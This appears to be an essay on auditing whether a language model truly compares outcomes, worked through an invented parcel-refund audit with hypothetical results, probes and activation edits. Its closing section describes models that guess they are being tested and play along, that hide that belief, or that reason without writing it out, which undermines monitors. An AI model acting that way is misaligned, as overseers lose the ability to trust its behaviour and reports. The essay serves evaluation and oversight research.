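Speech at 200 words a minute, with about 5 bits per word, carries 16.7 bits per second. Shieber generously allows one bit of storage in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, throughout a sphere with a radius of 6.9 billion light years. This gives about 2⁶¹⁰ bits, enough for 610/16.7 = 37 seconds. A radius ten times larger would add only 0.6 seconds. Because signals need time to cross the machine, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre, the limit would be 5.6 seconds.

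*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) measures this waste of space. The "intelligence density" of a table with *m* entries of *b* bits each is log₂ *m* / (*mb*). A table with 1,000 entries of 10 bits scores about 0.001, and a table large enough for conversation scores practically zero.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. He adds that anyone who requires a system to be compact concedes his point, because compactness is a condition on what happens inside the system. He seems right about the definition. But an auditor examines a real system, and no real system is a complete table of conversations. A long and varied behavioural test can therefore rule out a pure lookup table.

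Limiting a program's size rules out a giant lookup table, but not every other program that fails to compare outcomes. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson reports the argument that a compact program could pass the Turing test only if it represented concepts and had some ability to learn and reason. He finds the argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. Even if it is right, a program could represent concepts without comparing outcomes. A chess network is compact and plays very well, yet it seems to score moves largely separately. Block also suggests that a modest lookup table combined with some conversational tricks might do as well as people who get bored and stop paying attention.

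The argument from size can't rule out a lookup table when the task is small. A table of forty rows is enough to answer forty test prompts, and a published test and its answers may have been in the model's training data. A good audit therefore needs many new combinations of facts.

### An invented audit

Suppose a firm uses a language model to answer customers whose parcels never arrived. The model can send command K, which refunds the customer on one of 100 brands of gift card, or command M, which escalates the complaint to one of 100 local staff teams that arrange compensation. An auditor invents the brands and teams, gives each a value between £10 and £60, and trains a copy of the model on documents that describe them, so that prompts need only include the names. The firm instructs the model to get each customer the more valuable outcome. In the main test, a refund comes on an Alder card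 worth £40, while the Birch team usually arranges £30. The results in this example are also hypothetical.

The auditor first has to decide where the system ends, which here means including the copy with its weights fixed, its instructions and a single conversation. If the firm retrains its model every week on customers' ratings, the auditor would report on the retraining separately, because it could adapt to a change that the model itself doesn't respond to. As a control, the auditor runs the model with and without the software around it. If the complete product never refunds onto cards worth more than £50, but the model alone does so in 45% of such cases, the limit must come from the software. Without this check, the auditor could credit the model with someone else's decision. But if the auditor excludes too much, such as a notepad in which the model compares its options, a chooser can look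 like a mechanism.

The auditor then lists the options and outcomes. Ordinary conversations might reveal a third option, such as asking for a photograph, which the model does in 12 of 100. The model may also care about something other than the customer's money, such as ending the conversation quickly or pleasing a grader. A second auditor makes a separate list as a control, because a model that pursues an unlisted goal could look aimless. In a separate conversation, the auditor asks the model what each command does and what each outcome is worth. Correct answers can be falsely reassuring, as when one small model correctly reported a wall in its maze and then walked into it.

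### Changing what the commands do

The next three steps change what the commands lead to or what the outcomes are worth. Each row of the table comes from 200 cases with the Alder card and the Birch team.

| Condition | Model sends K |
|---|---|
| Normal | 90% |
| Notice about an unrelated change | 89% |
| Commands swapped, model told | 15% |
| Alder cards now worthless | 22% |
| Birch team now pays nothing | 95% |
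| Both commands disconnected | 4% |

To swap the consequences, the auditor makes K escalate and M refund, and tells the model so in a notice. A model with a habit of sending K whenever a parcel is lost would keep doing so. The unrelated notice is the control, since any interruption might change the model's behaviour. The drop to 15% could still come from the rule "after a swap, send the other command", so some notices should swap the commands only for orders from abroad. If the model had not changed its behaviour, it might not have treated the notice as true. The arbitrary names K and M at least prevent it from relying on the usual meaning of "refund".

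For the devaluation test, the auditor returns the commands to normal. One copy of the model trains on documents reporting that shops have stopped accepting Alder cards, and another on documents reporting that the Birch team has run out of money. Neither set mentions K or M, and the model sees no results during the test. If the model needs a bad experience before it changes, both copies would send K 90% of the time. Each copy is a control for the other, because both have had extra training and bad news. The auditor also asks each copy in a separate conversation whether it believes the news, since a copy that has forgotten it would fail for the wrong reason. The first copy could also pass for the wrong reason, by avoiding anything connected with the word "Alder". To check for this, the auditor can move the Birch team to an office called Alder House and see whether the model still escalates.

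The auditor then disconnects the commands. A notice explains that neither works today, that staff have already drawn lots to decide what each customer gets, and that sending a command keeps the customer waiting for another minute. The model may also send nothing. If it acts for the sake of the outcome, the values should no longer affect its choice:

sensitivity = rate of K when the card is worth £10 more − rate of K when it is worth £10 less

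Suppose the sensitivity is 90 − 11 = 79 percentage points when the commands work and 4 − 3 = 1 point when they are disconnected. A model that just names the side with the more valuable outcome would still have a high sensitivity after the disconnection. As a control, the auditor adds the minute's wait while the commands still work, and the model sends a command in 97% of cases, so the wait alone did not stop it. The model might have taken "disconnected" as an order to do nothing, which would be a false pass. Disconnecting only K helps to rule this out, because the model should then send M if £30 is worth a minute's wait. If the model had kept sending commands after the notice, the reason might have been that it suspected they still worked.

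### Predicting the choice

The auditor now compares how well a goal and a rule predict the model's choices in 100 new pairings of cards and teams. The goal is to get the customer the more valuable outcome. The rule, which the auditor fitted to earlier cases, is to send K for any card worth more than £35 and M otherwise. It ignores the teams. Suppose the model's choices match the goal in 90 cases and the rule in 70. If each description gets its own success rate as its probability of being right, their scores are:

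goal: −(90 ln 0.9 + 10 ln 0.1) = 32.5

rule: −(70 ln 0.7 + 30 ln 0.3) = 61.1

coin: 100 ln 2 = 69.3

The goal scores much lower, which is better. Kenton and colleagues object that a goal cannot compress a single yes-or-no decision, because the decision's description is already very short, but this problem does not arise with a hundred decisions.

This step catches a model that picks certain cards regardless of the alternative. New pairings are an essential control against a lookup table. There are only 10,000 possible pairings, so a table of all the answers would take 10,000 bits, or little more than a kilobyte. But a table filled in from 500 observed pairings would have no entry for the other 9,500.

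The goal could predict behavior better than the rules only because the auditor has tried weak rules. The rule "look up both values and send the command with the higher one" would predict just as well as the goal, but a system that follows it is comparing outcomes. A more serious worry is that a different goal, such as pleasing a grader that gives high marks for valuable outcomes, would lead to the same predictions.

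### Reading and altering the outcomes

The auditor trains two probes on the model's activations from before the model sends a command, one for the value of the refund and one for the value of escalating. The auditor trains them on 70 brands and 70 teams and tests them on the other 30 of each, using the probes to predict which of any two cases has the more valuable rejected outcome. A text-only baseline should be right about half the time, because it was not trained on these names. If it does much better, the prompts are leaking the answer.

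Suppose the probes correctly identify the more valuable of two rejected outcomes 72% of the time. This doesn't show that the model represents the outcomes it rejects, because a probe that reads only the winning value could do nearly as well. An outcome that loses to one worth £60 is usually worth more than an outcome that loses to one worth £20. If the values are evenly spread and the model always picks the better outcome, ranking the losers by the value of the winners is right two thirds of the time. The auditor should therefore compare only cases with equally valuable winners, where this shortcut is right 50% of the time. If the probes still score 63% over enough cases, the model probably represents something about the rejected outcome.

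A negative result may mean that the auditor used the wrong kind of probe or looked too late. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that a small model stored a rough map of its maze in a non-linear form, which a probe that only adds up weighted activations can miss. As the model reasoned, its activations came to encode less about the wider layout and more about the next move. The auditor should try more flexible probes and read the activations at several points in the model's reasoning.

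The last step tests whether the model uses the information the probes detect. The auditor edits the activations so that the Birch team seems to pay more, and leaves the Alder card at £40.

| Value of the Birch team after the edit | Model sends M |
|---|---|
| £30 (no edit) | 10% |
| £35 | 17% |
| £45 | 64% |
| £55 | 88% |

The choice changes mostly around £40, as expected if the model is making a comparison. As a control, random vectors of the same size as the largest edit raise M only to 13%. If the information were present but unused, the edits would have no more effect than the random vectors.

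To check that the edit does not just push the model towards the letter M, the auditor swaps the commands, tells the model, and repeats the £55 edit. K now leads to the Birch team, and the model sends it 55% of the time instead of 15%. The edit therefore added 78 points to M before the swap but only 40 to K after it. If the two influences simply add up:

effect of the value + push towards M = 78

effect of the value − push towards M = 40

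The value accounts for 59 points and the push for 19, so about three quarters of the original effect followed the outcome. If the edit had done nothing, the model might still have been comparing values it had reread in the earlier text.

### A model that knows it is a test

A notice that two commands have swapped functions is unusual, so a capable model may guess its purpose and behave as it thinks the auditor wants. GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between its grader and its user as a test. Models don't always mention such suspicions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to put the model's activations into words and another to rebuild them from the description. When the researchers used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases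 where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

The auditor could use such descriptions to sort the 200 cases with swapped commands. Suppose 60 show signs that the model suspected a test, and the model sent K in 8% of those 60 and 18% of the other 140. It would then have adapted to the swap in both groups, so it probably wasn't only playing along with the auditor. But the descriptions may have missed some suspicions. The firm's own records are a useful check, because real cards sometimes lose value without an auditor's involvement.

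Reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to check it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that this makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations directly. But Lindsey's team at Anthropic judges that its interpretability tools are not yet reliable enough as a primary line of defence. The firm should keep the £50 limit in its software even if its model passes every step of the audit.
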